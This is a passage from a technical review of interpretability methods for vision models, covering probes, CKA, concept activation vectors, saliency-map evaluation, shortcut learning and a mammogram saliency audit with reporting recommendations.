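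Adding more units of the same kind quickly shrinks the effect of the starting angle, from 0.5 for four units to about 0.02 for 16. But training can bring the effect back by making many units prefer the same few directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders on rotated copies of a single handwritten Japanese character. Two networks had lower CKA the further apart their starting angles were, with a correlation of −0.91. The starting angle had no clear relation to how well a network rebuilt the images.

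They also rotated a photograph and recorded its representations in ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. The similarities between representations again varied with the starting angle. These models need not treat all angles alike, so the differences may affect the models' behavior. The experiment therefore shows only that the confound can arise in standard vision models.

### Which units someone measures

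Many analyses use only some of a layer's units, and the choice of units can determine the result. Recording only the first unit of model A would give a CKA of 1 with model B, and recording only the second would give 1 with model C. Suppose A's representation is rotated by 45 degrees, so that its two units hold $(3e + h)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(3e - h)/\sqrt{2}$. The rotation doesn't change any distances or the CKA for the full representation, but either unit alone now gives 0.90 with B and 0.10 with C.

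*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures this dependence by splitting the units into two random halves, computing a table of distances from each half, and taking the rank correlation between the tables. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits. In one demonstration, rotating a representation so that its units became its principal components reduced the score from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA between the original and rotated versions remained exactly 1.

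Raju then scored 170 pretrained vision models on six datasets. DINOv2 was in the bottom quarter on five of them, though its representations work very well for new tasks. A model with a low score can therefore still be good, but conclusions drawn from a few of its units may be unreliable. Raju also trained linear probes on random subsets of units. Among models whose representations suited the task equally well, those with higher scores had more consistent probe results on five of the six datasets.

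### What a probe can and can't establish

A linear probe on 768 units can fit almost any labels for up to 769 images, including random ones, so only its accuracy on new images is informative. Even that accuracy can mislead if the training and test sets overlap, for example by containing different X-rays of the same patients. One way to check for this leakage is to assign each patient a random label, shared by all of that patient's images, and retrain the probe. If its accuracy on the test images is above chance, it is using the identity of patients who appear in both sets, and the original probe may have done so too.

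A probe may also detect a different property from the one it is named for. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a trained network's representations, using labels that an easy and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As the features became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. Similarly, a probe for "tumour" could detect the type of scanner if scanner type and tumours are correlated in the probe's training images.

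If a probe succeeds on new, balanced images, the layer contains the information, but the network may not have learned to extract it, and the output may not depend on it. In the experiments with 32 binary inputs, a linear readout recovered the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A probe can also read the easy property perfectly from model A, which never uses it.

A linear probe's failure to find a feature is also inconclusive, because a network can use the feature in a form that the probe misses. For example, a linear probe can't reliably tell whether the sum of four binary inputs is odd, even if it receives the inputs themselves. The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues gives an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step works correctly on information that no simple probe could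 read. There is no reason for training to produce an encoding this extreme.

### Controls

Each control covers only some of these problems, so a careful study needs several.

| Control | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Untrained network of the same design | Similarity or probe accuracy that comes from the images or the architecture |
| Shuffled images | Chance similarity from too few images or from searching many layers |
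| Probe trained on random labels | Memorisation, or overlap between training and test images |
| Same network retrained with new seeds | Differences that have nothing to do with the task |
| Random halves of the units | Results that depend on which units were available |
| Several similarity measures | Effects of outliers, of scaling and of the choice of distance |

The untrained network should go through the whole analysis, including centring and the choice of layer. If two trained networks have a CKA of 0.8 and two untrained ones have 0.75, training explains little of the resemblance. Retraining a network shows how much copies of the same design differ. If two such copies have a CKA of 0.7, then a CKA of 0.65 between two designs is no evidence that the designs differ much.

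Using several measures guards against a result that depends on one formula. Gao and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew which of two models had generated the data. In one setting, RSA with correlation distance identified the right model more often than regression did, but RSA with Euclidean distance did not. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that different versions of CKA give different scores for the same data, so a report should name the exact version. It should also give the number of images and the effective dimension.

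Agreement among measures is weaker evidence than it seems because most of them respond to variance in much the same way. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results from RSA when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance. Testing whether the output depends on a feature requires changing the feature and running the network. In the 2024 experiments, they computed a concept direction by subtracting the average representation without a feature from the average with it, then moved each representation along that direction. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the answers about that feature and did not affect the answers about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature, which had less variance, took a smaller change to flip.

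This experiment can test only features that someone has already thought of. A very large change to the representation can also mask other features that normally contribute to the answer, making one feature look like the only cause. It helps to start with small changes and to also edit the feature into or out of the image, since changing the representation directly may produce one that no real image has.

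## Comparing saliency maps with representation geometry

Representation geometry shows what information a layer encodes, while the gradient of a logit shows how the later layers respond to that information. The two can differ completely. In the four-image example, a probe reads the easy property from model A without error, but A's output never depends on that property.

The chain rule shows how they fit together. Let $\phi(x)$ be a layer's representation of image $x$, and let $h_c$ be the function that the later layers compute from it, so that $S_c(x) = h_c(\phi(x))$. The gradient map is then

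$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = J(x)^\top\, \nabla h_c(\phi(x))$$

where $J(x)$ holds the slope of every unit with respect to every pixel. A pixel can score zero because the layer doesn't respond to it, or because the later layers ignore the response. The map looks the same in both cases, but a probe on the layer can help tell them apart.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a gradient in a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra":

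1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of the paper's examples, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. Record a layer's representations of both sets and train a linear classifier to separate them.
3. Take the vector $v$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept direction.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute the derivative of the "zebra" logit along that direction, $D(x) = \nabla h_c(\phi(x)) \cdot v$.
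5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which $D(x)$ is positive.
6. Repeat with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

The result describes the whole class. Kim and colleagues found that in two ImageNet networks, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but the concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron".

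The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, not its size. If the derivative is 0.01 for each of five zebra images, the score is 1. If it is 5 for four of them and −1 for the fifth, the score is 0.8, although the logit responds far more strongly. Reporting the average derivative as well avoids this problem. In the last layer before the logits, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1, even for a meaningless direction.

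Comparing the scores with 0.5 is also a weak test, because every repeat uses the same concept pictures. Fifty unrelated photographs would also give similar directions each time, and over 500 repeats even a small deviation from 0.5 becomes significant. A better control treats many random sets of pictures as concepts and compares their scores with those of the real concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the significance test as a comparison with random vectors.

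### The caption experiment

To compare concept scores with saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each one. The caption always named the right class for one network, while random words replaced a fixed share of the captions for three others. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the photograph rather than the caption.

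By this standard, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption and others on the picture. The concept scores closely matched these results. For cabs, the score for the picture was high in every network. For cucumbers, both that score and accuracy without captions rose as captions became less reliable.

Fifty people recruited online then judged integrated gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps from the networks trained with 0% and 100% random captions. In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They rated the more important one higher 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For photographs of cabs, they rated the caption as more important to the network trained with 0%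 random captions, although that network had relied more on the picture.

This is good evidence that people can't reliably tell from these maps what a network relies on. The comparison with concept scores is less fair, since nobody in the study had to interpret the scores. The ground truth is also approximate, because a network that is accurate without captions might still follow the caption when it conflicts with the picture. Photographs of cabs captioned "cucumber" would have tested this. Concept tests also need the user to name the right concept, which is why they failed to expose unknown shortcuts in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues.

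### When a direction doesn't match its concept

A probe can be accurate and still give a poor direction, which makes the concept score unreliable. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a ResNet-50. For each object, such as a horse, they collected pictures without horses that the probe had mistaken for horse pictures, then trained a second probe with these mistakes as its "horse" examples. The second probes were never trained on labelled pictures of their objects, yet they detected them with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

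The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Part of that similarity comes from the design, because the first probe selected the second probe's examples. A picture mistaken for a horse may also show a cow, which shares real features with horses. The 74% accuracy still shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without representing its concept.

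Concepts that occur together in the examples can distort a concept score. Suppose one unit responds to stripes and another to red, and every striped example is also red. The concept direction for "striped" is then about (0.71, 0.71). A "fire engine" logit that depends only on the red unit has a positive derivative, 0.71, along this direction for every image, so "striped" gets a score of 1. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled and recommend checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities. In a skin-cancer classifier, they found that entanglement made the concept scores uninterpretable, and that the choice of pictures without the concept could substantially change what a direction meant.

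A suppressor can give a probe the wrong direction even when the examples are well chosen. In the earlier watermark example, $x_1$ held a signal plus noise and $x_2$ held the noise alone. If two units hold these values and the signal is the concept, the best probe's direction is (0.71, −0.71). But adding the concept to an image changes only $x_1$, so the right direction is (1, 0). Lampinen and colleagues used the difference between the average representations with and without the concept, which gives this direction.

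| Logit | Derivative along the probe's direction | Derivative along the difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$, which equals the concept | 1.41 | 1 |
| $-x_2$, which depends only on the noise | 0.71 | 0 |

With the probe's direction, the concept gets a score of 1 for an unrelated logit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that the difference of averages is more robust to noise than a probe. But using the difference of averages doesn't solve entanglement, since the averages would still mix stripes with red.

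Concept scores also depend on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two directions in different layers consistent if adding either one has the same effect for every image. A single ReLU is enough to prevent this. Adding 1 to a unit at 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to a unit at −2 leaves the output at 0, so no fixed change to the next layer matches both. A concept can therefore score high in one layer and low in another even if both calculations are correct. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

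Directions can also depend on position. If the stripes are always on the left in the examples, the probe may learn "stripes on the left". Separate directions for left and right can be useful for testing whether a model treats stripes the same way in both places. For ordinary concept tests, though, the examples should vary in position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that probes designed to ignore position, or to match the part of the image that holds the concept, generally gave better directions.

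Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, built directions for handwritten digits from pairs of representations on either side of the boundary between two digits. In almost all cases, these directions raised the target digit's logit more than a probe's direction did. Walker takes this as evidence that they better represent the relationship between the digits. But the gradient is the direction that raises a logit fastest, whatever concept the user has in mind, so a large effect on the logit is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept well.

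### Images that are similar for the wrong reason

Many classifiers now start from a model trained without class labels, and users often judge such a model by whether it gives related images similar representations. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used saliency maps to find out why two representations were similar. The similarity was the dot product of the two representations. For each unit, they ran layer-wise relevance propagation on both images and multiplied the results:

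$$\text{score}(i, j) = \sum_k R_i\big(\phi_k(x)\big)\, R_j\big(\phi_k(x')\big)$$

Here $R_i(\phi_k(x))$ is the relevance of region $i$ for unit $k$. Every pair of regions, one from each image, gets a score, and the scores show what the images have in common according to the model.

Suppose a model represents an X-ray by the numbers $(3t, d)$, where $t$ is 1 if the image carries a text annotation and $d$ is 1 if the patient has a lung disease. Two annotated images of patients with the disease have a dot-product similarity of 9 + 1 = 10. Their representations lie close together, as a doctor would want, but 90% of the similarity comes from the text annotation.

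Kauffmann and colleagues found that in PubMedCLIP, a medical version of the image-and-caption model CLIP, the similarity between pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients came from text-like annotations on both images. A classifier built on these representations had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for patients with and without COVID-19) of 88.6%. The X-rays came from two collections, and only one contained COVID-19 cases. On that collection, the balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier mislabeled 40% of the images without COVID-19 as showing it.

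The 40% is 10 of 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The representation may not be the only cause. In the classifier's training data, 62% of the images from one collection showed COVID-19 and none from the other did, so the classifier could use an image's source as a shortcut for detecting COVID-19.

The experiments on ImageNet photographs provide stronger evidence. The maps showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. For fish, CLIP matched human faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the people holding the fish. Both of these models learn to give two altered crops of a photograph similar representations, and a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match the crops. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each model's representations and measured their accuracy in per cent:

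| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without its main text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Model trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and hardly affected the other models. Removing the feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer almost eliminated the drop. These interventions confirm what the saliency maps suggested about text. The saliency maps alone would be weak evidence because some versions of relevance propagation do badly in the randomisation test.

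The evidence for fish is weaker because nobody edited the people out of the pictures, and photographs with people may be harder for other reasons. The model trained with labels also lost 2 points on these photographs, which leaves a clear excess loss for Barlow Twins (7.5 points) but a small one for SimCLR (3.6).

These figures come from the 2024 preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, warns in its summary, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, that a widely used base model can become a single point of failure, because every classifier built on it may inherit the flaw.

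### Retraining only the last layer

Geometry can also correct a conclusion drawn from a map. A network may have learned what a duck looks like even if its map for a duck highlights the surrounding water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that networks often learn an object's features even when their predictions rely on the background.

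They used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird type in 95% of images. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird type and background and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. They also tested the same networks on birds against a plain grey background.

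| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained only on images with matching backgrounds did very badly when bird and background conflicted. With the background removed, it recognised the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data, so it had learned the birds' features, but the background had more influence on its output.

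These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every image wrong when the digit conflicted with the label. A probe on the last convolutional layer could still distinguish coats from dresses with high accuracy. Probes distinguished cars from trucks well only if the digit had been wrong in at least 1% of the training images.

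This suggests a simple repair, which is to replace only the last layer with one trained on images in which the background doesn't predict the bird. In model A's representation, $(3e, h)$, let $e$ now stand for the background and $h$ for the bird. A last layer with weights (1, 1) computes $3e + h$, whose sign depends only on the background. Changing the weights to (0, 1) makes the answer depend only on the bird.

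On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. A leading method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst groups reached 91.4%. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped the model classify birds in their usual settings.

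Retraining only the last layer has limits as a repair. When an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 predicts the class that matches the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

Some researchers reported that last-layer retraining helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the original training set, which suggested that the procedure itself removed shortcuts. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later tested this by varying the balance of both sets while keeping their sizes fixed. Retraining helped substantially only when the new data were better balanced than the old, and worst-group accuracy was then close to that of a whole network trained on data with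 the same balance. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the data, but it requires a representation that already contains the right feature.

Retraining on very few images may not be enough to correct a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retrained last layers on 32 images, eight from each group. In a task where the brightness of a square determined the class and the background was the shortcut, average accuracy over the groups rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. On microscope images of tissue with a strong shortcut, it rose from 55.3% to 63.2%. With 372 images of ovarian follicles, it rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. The 32 images came from the original training set, which Delzer and Bender think probably weakened the method. The network had already learned to classify most of these images correctly, which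 left few errors for retraining to correct.

The representation in the square task must have contained the right feature, even though the gain was small. Another method in the same study also retrained only the last layer, with the same earlier layers, and reached 94.5%. That method generated new images in which the shortcut changed and the true feature stayed the same. It needed an image generator and a second model, trained on balanced data, to label the images.

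Newer kinds of model also fail to use information they encode. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied small models that answer questions about images, using simulated street scenes that were identical except for one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present. Linear probes could detect whether an object was present from the middle layers of the image encoder through to the last layer of the language model, but often could not detect which way it was facing. In some cases the probe succeeded and the model still answered incorrectly. A better image encoder would not fix such an error, because the information had already reached the last layer.

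### Reading the two results together

For a given feature, a user can ask whether a probe finds it in the representation and whether the saliency map marks it. Each combination has more than one explanation:

| Probe finds it | Map marks it | Likely explanation | Another possibility | Deciding intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model relies on the feature | The map marks it only because it is conspicuous | Edit the feature in the image, then change the representation along the concept direction |
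| Yes | No | The later layers ignore the feature | Saturation hides it, or it has no clear location | Edit the feature in the image; to see whether the model could use it, retrain the last layer on balanced data |
| No | Yes | The map copies the image | The model encodes the feature in a form the probe misses | Edit the feature in the image; if the output changes, try other layers and a non-linear probe |
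| No | No | The model doesn't use the feature | Both methods miss it | Add the feature to images without it and remove it from images with it |

Editing the image comes first in every row because it tests the model's output without relying on the map or the probe. The edit should look natural and change only the feature being tested, which is easy for a watermark but difficult for the texture of a tumour.

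Where a clean edit is impossible, the user can intervene on the representation. One of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested gives every image the same amount of a concept. With a direction $v$ of length 1 and a reference representation $z$, such as the average for images without the concept, the new representation is

$$\phi' = \phi - \big((\phi - z) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

If intervening along $v$ changes the logit much more than interventions of the same size along random directions do, the later layers respond to something along $v$. That may not be the named concept alone, because $v$ may not isolate it. For example, if $v$ mixes stripes with red, the intervention removes some of both.

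The probe and the saliency map must also refer to the same part of the model. A probe on the class token can disagree with a map of the patches because information has moved between tokens. For the same reason, a probe may detect a bird in a large-norm token whose image patch shows only sky. Testing the whole representation avoids mistaking this for evidence that the bird was in that patch.

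## A complete check of saliency maps for mammograms

On a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, glandular tissue and many cancers both look white. Dense breasts contain a lot of glandular tissue, which can hide a cancer. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts, then ran several controls to find out why.

The study used 1,345 views from 751 patients. A view is an image of one breast from above or from the side, and every view in the study contained a malignant lesion that a radiologist had outlined. The breast was dense in 632 views. Jaheen trained three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and split the data so that each map came from a network that had not trained on that patient. For each view, Jaheen made a Grad-CAM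 map, an integrated gradients map with a black baseline, and an occlusion map. The occlusion method blurs one 12.5 mm window at a time and records how far the malignancy logit falls. Jaheen scored only the positive part of each map.

### Two scores and their chance levels

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the lesion or within 5 mm of it. Some hits happen by chance. For a round lesion 10 mm across, the target zone is 20 mm across and has four times the lesion's area. A random point in the breast would land in that zone 2.0% of the time for a dense breast of the study's median area (159 cm² of the image) and 1.6% of the time for a non-dense breast of median area (198 cm²), so chance hits are slightly more likely in dense breasts.

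The pointing game ignores everything except the peak. The other score, called the energy lift, compares the average score inside the lesion with the average in the rest of the breast. If $E$ is the share of the map's total score that falls on the lesion and $\pi$ is the lesion's share of the breast area, then

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/\pi}{(1-E)/(1-\pi)}$$

The result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. A map with the same score everywhere gets 0 bits whatever the lesion's size. The raw share $E$ would be misleading because it ignores the lesion's size. A map that puts 2% of its score on the lesion gets about +1 bit if the lesion fills 1% of the breast, but about −1 bit if it fills 4%.

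Jaheen mixes 1% of a uniform map into each map, which keeps the result finite when the lesion gets no score. The highest possible result is then 13.3 bits for a lesion that fills 1% of the breast and 11.3 bits for one that fills 4%. Because smaller lesions can still reach higher results, the comparison between groups also has to account for lesion size.

### How the controls change the result

Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. Chance hits can't explain the difference, since random peaks would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. The table gives the gap for each kind of map, before and after adjusting for differences between the cases. Negative numbers mean the maps were worse in dense breasts.

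| Map | Hits per 100 lesions | Hits, adjusted | Ratio in bits | Ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

The adjustment matters because the two groups have different mixes of cancers. Calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than masses (solid lumps). Multiplying the difference in frequency by the difference in score gives a gap of about half a bit between the groups, which would appear even if density had no effect on the maps.

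Jaheen used a regression to compare lesions of the same type and similar size, in breasts of similar size, with a few other factors held equal. After this adjustment, Grad-CAM's ratio was 10% lower in dense breasts instead of 45% lower, and the 95% interval included zero. The gaps in hits shrank by about half. The remaining gaps for Grad-CAM and occlusion were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

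Occlusion's remaining gap of −0.56 bits was significant in the planned analysis, but it is not robust. Most of it came from EfficientNet (−1.19 bits, against −0.07 for ResNet-50). The planned regression was also based on the assumption that lesion type and the other factors affect all three kinds of map equally, and a statistical test supported dropping that assumption. Without it, the three gaps were between −0.17 and −0.24 bits and none was significant. Jaheen labels this version exploratory, meaning that it came after the main analysis.

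Whether to adjust for lesion type is debatable. If dense tissue hides masses, radiologists find fewer of them in dense breasts, so calcifications make up a larger share of the cancers found there. Adjusting for lesion type would then remove part of the effect that the study set out to measure. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted only for breast size, view and a marker of where the image came from, Grad-CAM still had a gap of −0.51 bits. Whichever adjustment is right, women with dense breasts would get the worse maps shown in the unadjusted columns.

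The next control was a contrast filter, which marks small bright spots by subtracting a blurrier copy of the image from a sharper one. It uses no classifier, yet it scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, about half of Grad-CAM's unadjusted gap, because lesions stand out less there. All three kinds of map had a larger gap than the filter, but only occlusion's was significantly larger after correction for multiple tests. These comparisons use unadjusted gaps, so lesion type may also explain part of the difference.

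Networks with random weights showed no gap. Jaheen ran this control on all the classifiers for Grad-CAM, but only on ResNet-50 for integrated gradients. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average slope by its brightness, so white normal tissue could reduce the lesion's share of the score in any network. The random networks' maps contain the same factor but show no gap, which helps rule out brightness alone as the cause.

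The control that most changes the meaning of the result tests the classifiers without using a map. Jaheen filled in the lesion and the 5 mm around it from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy score fell, then subtracted the average fall from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The resulting value was 0.34 logits lower in dense breasts, or 0.24 after an exploratory adjustment. The classifiers therefore relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, and a faithful map should put less of its score on the lesion there. At least part of the gap may therefore come from the classifiers, which also separated malignant from benign lesions less well in dense breasts (AUROC 0.755 against 0.820). None of the regressions included reliance on the lesion, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap this reliance explains.

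In a removal test (ROAD, scored by symmetric relevance gain), the maps marked pixels that mattered to the classifier in 94–99% of views. This suggests that the maps were not merely failing.

### What the study leaves open

All the images are digitised films from one collection, and every lesion is one that a radiologist had found. Cancers that dense tissue hid completely are missing, so the results may not hold for screening. Most of the results also come from a single training run per classifier. Jaheen trained with two more seeds for Grad-CAM only, and the adjusted gap varied as much between seeds as between kinds of network.

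The audit does not test whether individual maps are stable. A peak that misses the lesion might hit it after the model is retrained or a little noise is added, and the averages for each group would not show this.

It also leaves out representation geometry, which could help explain the lower reliance. A probe on the last layer, tested separately on dense and non-dense breasts, could show whether malignancy can be read from that layer in both groups. If the probe did well on dense breasts where the classifier did badly, retraining the last layer might be enough. If the probe failed there too, better images or a different network would probably be more promising.

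### Why an outline can't show what the classifier used

A radiologist draws the outline without reference to the classifier, so it is the same whether the classifier uses the lesion or a label on the film. Agreement between map and outline therefore measures plausibility. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, give the example of a chest tube, which suggests that a patient has a collapsed lung. Much of the tube may lie outside the outline of the collapse, so a faithful map of a classifier that relied on the tube would score badly.

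Arun and colleagues compared eight kinds of saliency map with radiologists' annotations on chest X-rays. As a control, they used the average of all the annotations in the training and validation images, which contains no information about the X-ray being tested. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the eight maps | 0.024–0.224 | 0.160–0.519 |
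| Average annotation | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on the annotations | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients by adding whole regions of the image, beat the average annotation on both tasks. But it failed the random-weight test on both, so the method that agreed best with the radiologists also gave the least evidence that its maps depended on what the network had learned. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network on annotations if the goal is to locate disease.

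The average annotation is also a stricter control than Jaheen's chance levels, which are calculated as if every part of the breast were equally likely to contain a lesion. A map could score above those levels just by highlighting places where lesions are common.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used radiologists' performance as an upper reference point. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and a separate group drew outlines for comparison. Grad-CAM generally did best of seven methods, but on average its peak fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the second group. Maps were worst for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which is another reason to adjust for lesion size. The two groups' outlines also differed, and their highest overlap, for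 an enlarged heart, was 0.72 out of 1.

A classifier can be accurate while its maps agree poorly with the outlines. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, Saporta and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.969, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. They note that either the model or the map could cause such a result. Filling in the device and rerunning the classifier, as Jaheen did with lesions, would help show which one is responsible.

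A saliency map can also highlight the right region when the prediction is wrong. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) examined integrated gradients maps for predictions that named the wrong disease. The maps still concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. For one of the three classifiers, a transformer, the map had marked 51.4% of the findings that the classifier missed. A doctor who saw the right region highlighted would have had no warning of the error.

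*Is our attention misplaced?* (2026) concludes that the attention of vision transformers is "not misplaced" because it agrees with radiologists' annotations at a rate of 94.72% on chest X-rays and 96.96% on mammograms. Such agreement shows only that the attention maps are plausible. The figures also need to be compared with a chance level. If agreement is counted pixel by pixel, a blank map agrees with the annotation on 97% of an image whose lesion covers 3%.

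### Whether maps help the people who read them

A map could help a doctor even if it explains the classifier imperfectly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heatmaps. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 23 of the 34 that measured effects on decisions reported an improvement.

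The second count mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the AI's prediction, so it is less encouraging than it looks. In one of the 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the further gain from the maps was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the maps, 31% changed for the worse.

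Other careful studies in the review give little support for heatmaps. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding tumour-location maps to the AI's output lowered diagnostic accuracy. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The review discusses this experiment but leaves it out of its main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. But 33 of the 51 studies in the review had ten or fewer clinicians, too few to settle whether maps help with particular tasks.

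Studies that report a benefit from saliency maps need the right comparison. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, published in February 2026, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM maps, and they read about 25% faster. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so seeing the same images a second time could account for some or all of both gains.

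*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) describes a better comparison, in which six ophthalmologists graded eye photographs with no AI help, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus marked regions. The difference between the last two conditions measures the effect of the marked regions, provided that the graders didn't do better in the later one because of practice.

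### What to report with a map

Whether a saliency map reveals a shortcut can depend on the method alone, so readers learn very little from a map that shows no shortcut unless they know which method produced it. A 2026 tutorial, *Stress-Testing Saliency Maps Before Clinical Deployment*, adds a bright marker to a corner of small chest X-rays, with its position depending on the diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 67.1% without the markers. In the worked example, Grad-CAM puts 2% of its score on the marker, integrated gradients 57% and occlusion nearly 100%. Occlusion had an advantage because its window was exactly the size of the marker.

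Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for the mathematical choices behind a map. Jaheen recommends reporting group gaps both before and after adjustment, separately for each classifier and alongside the controls. A report that combines the two would state at least the following:

| Item | What to state | In the mammogram study |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Class explained; logit, probability or difference between logits | Malignancy logit |
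| Method and settings | Layer, number of steps, window size, treatment of signs, colour scale | Last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM; 64–512 steps for integrated gradients; 12.5 mm window for occlusion; positive scores only |
| Baseline or replacement | The image or fill that stands for "nothing there" | Black image for integrated gradients; blur for occlusion |
| Data and training | Source of the images, separation of patients, number of seeds | One film collection; patients kept apart; one seed, plus two more for Grad-CAM |
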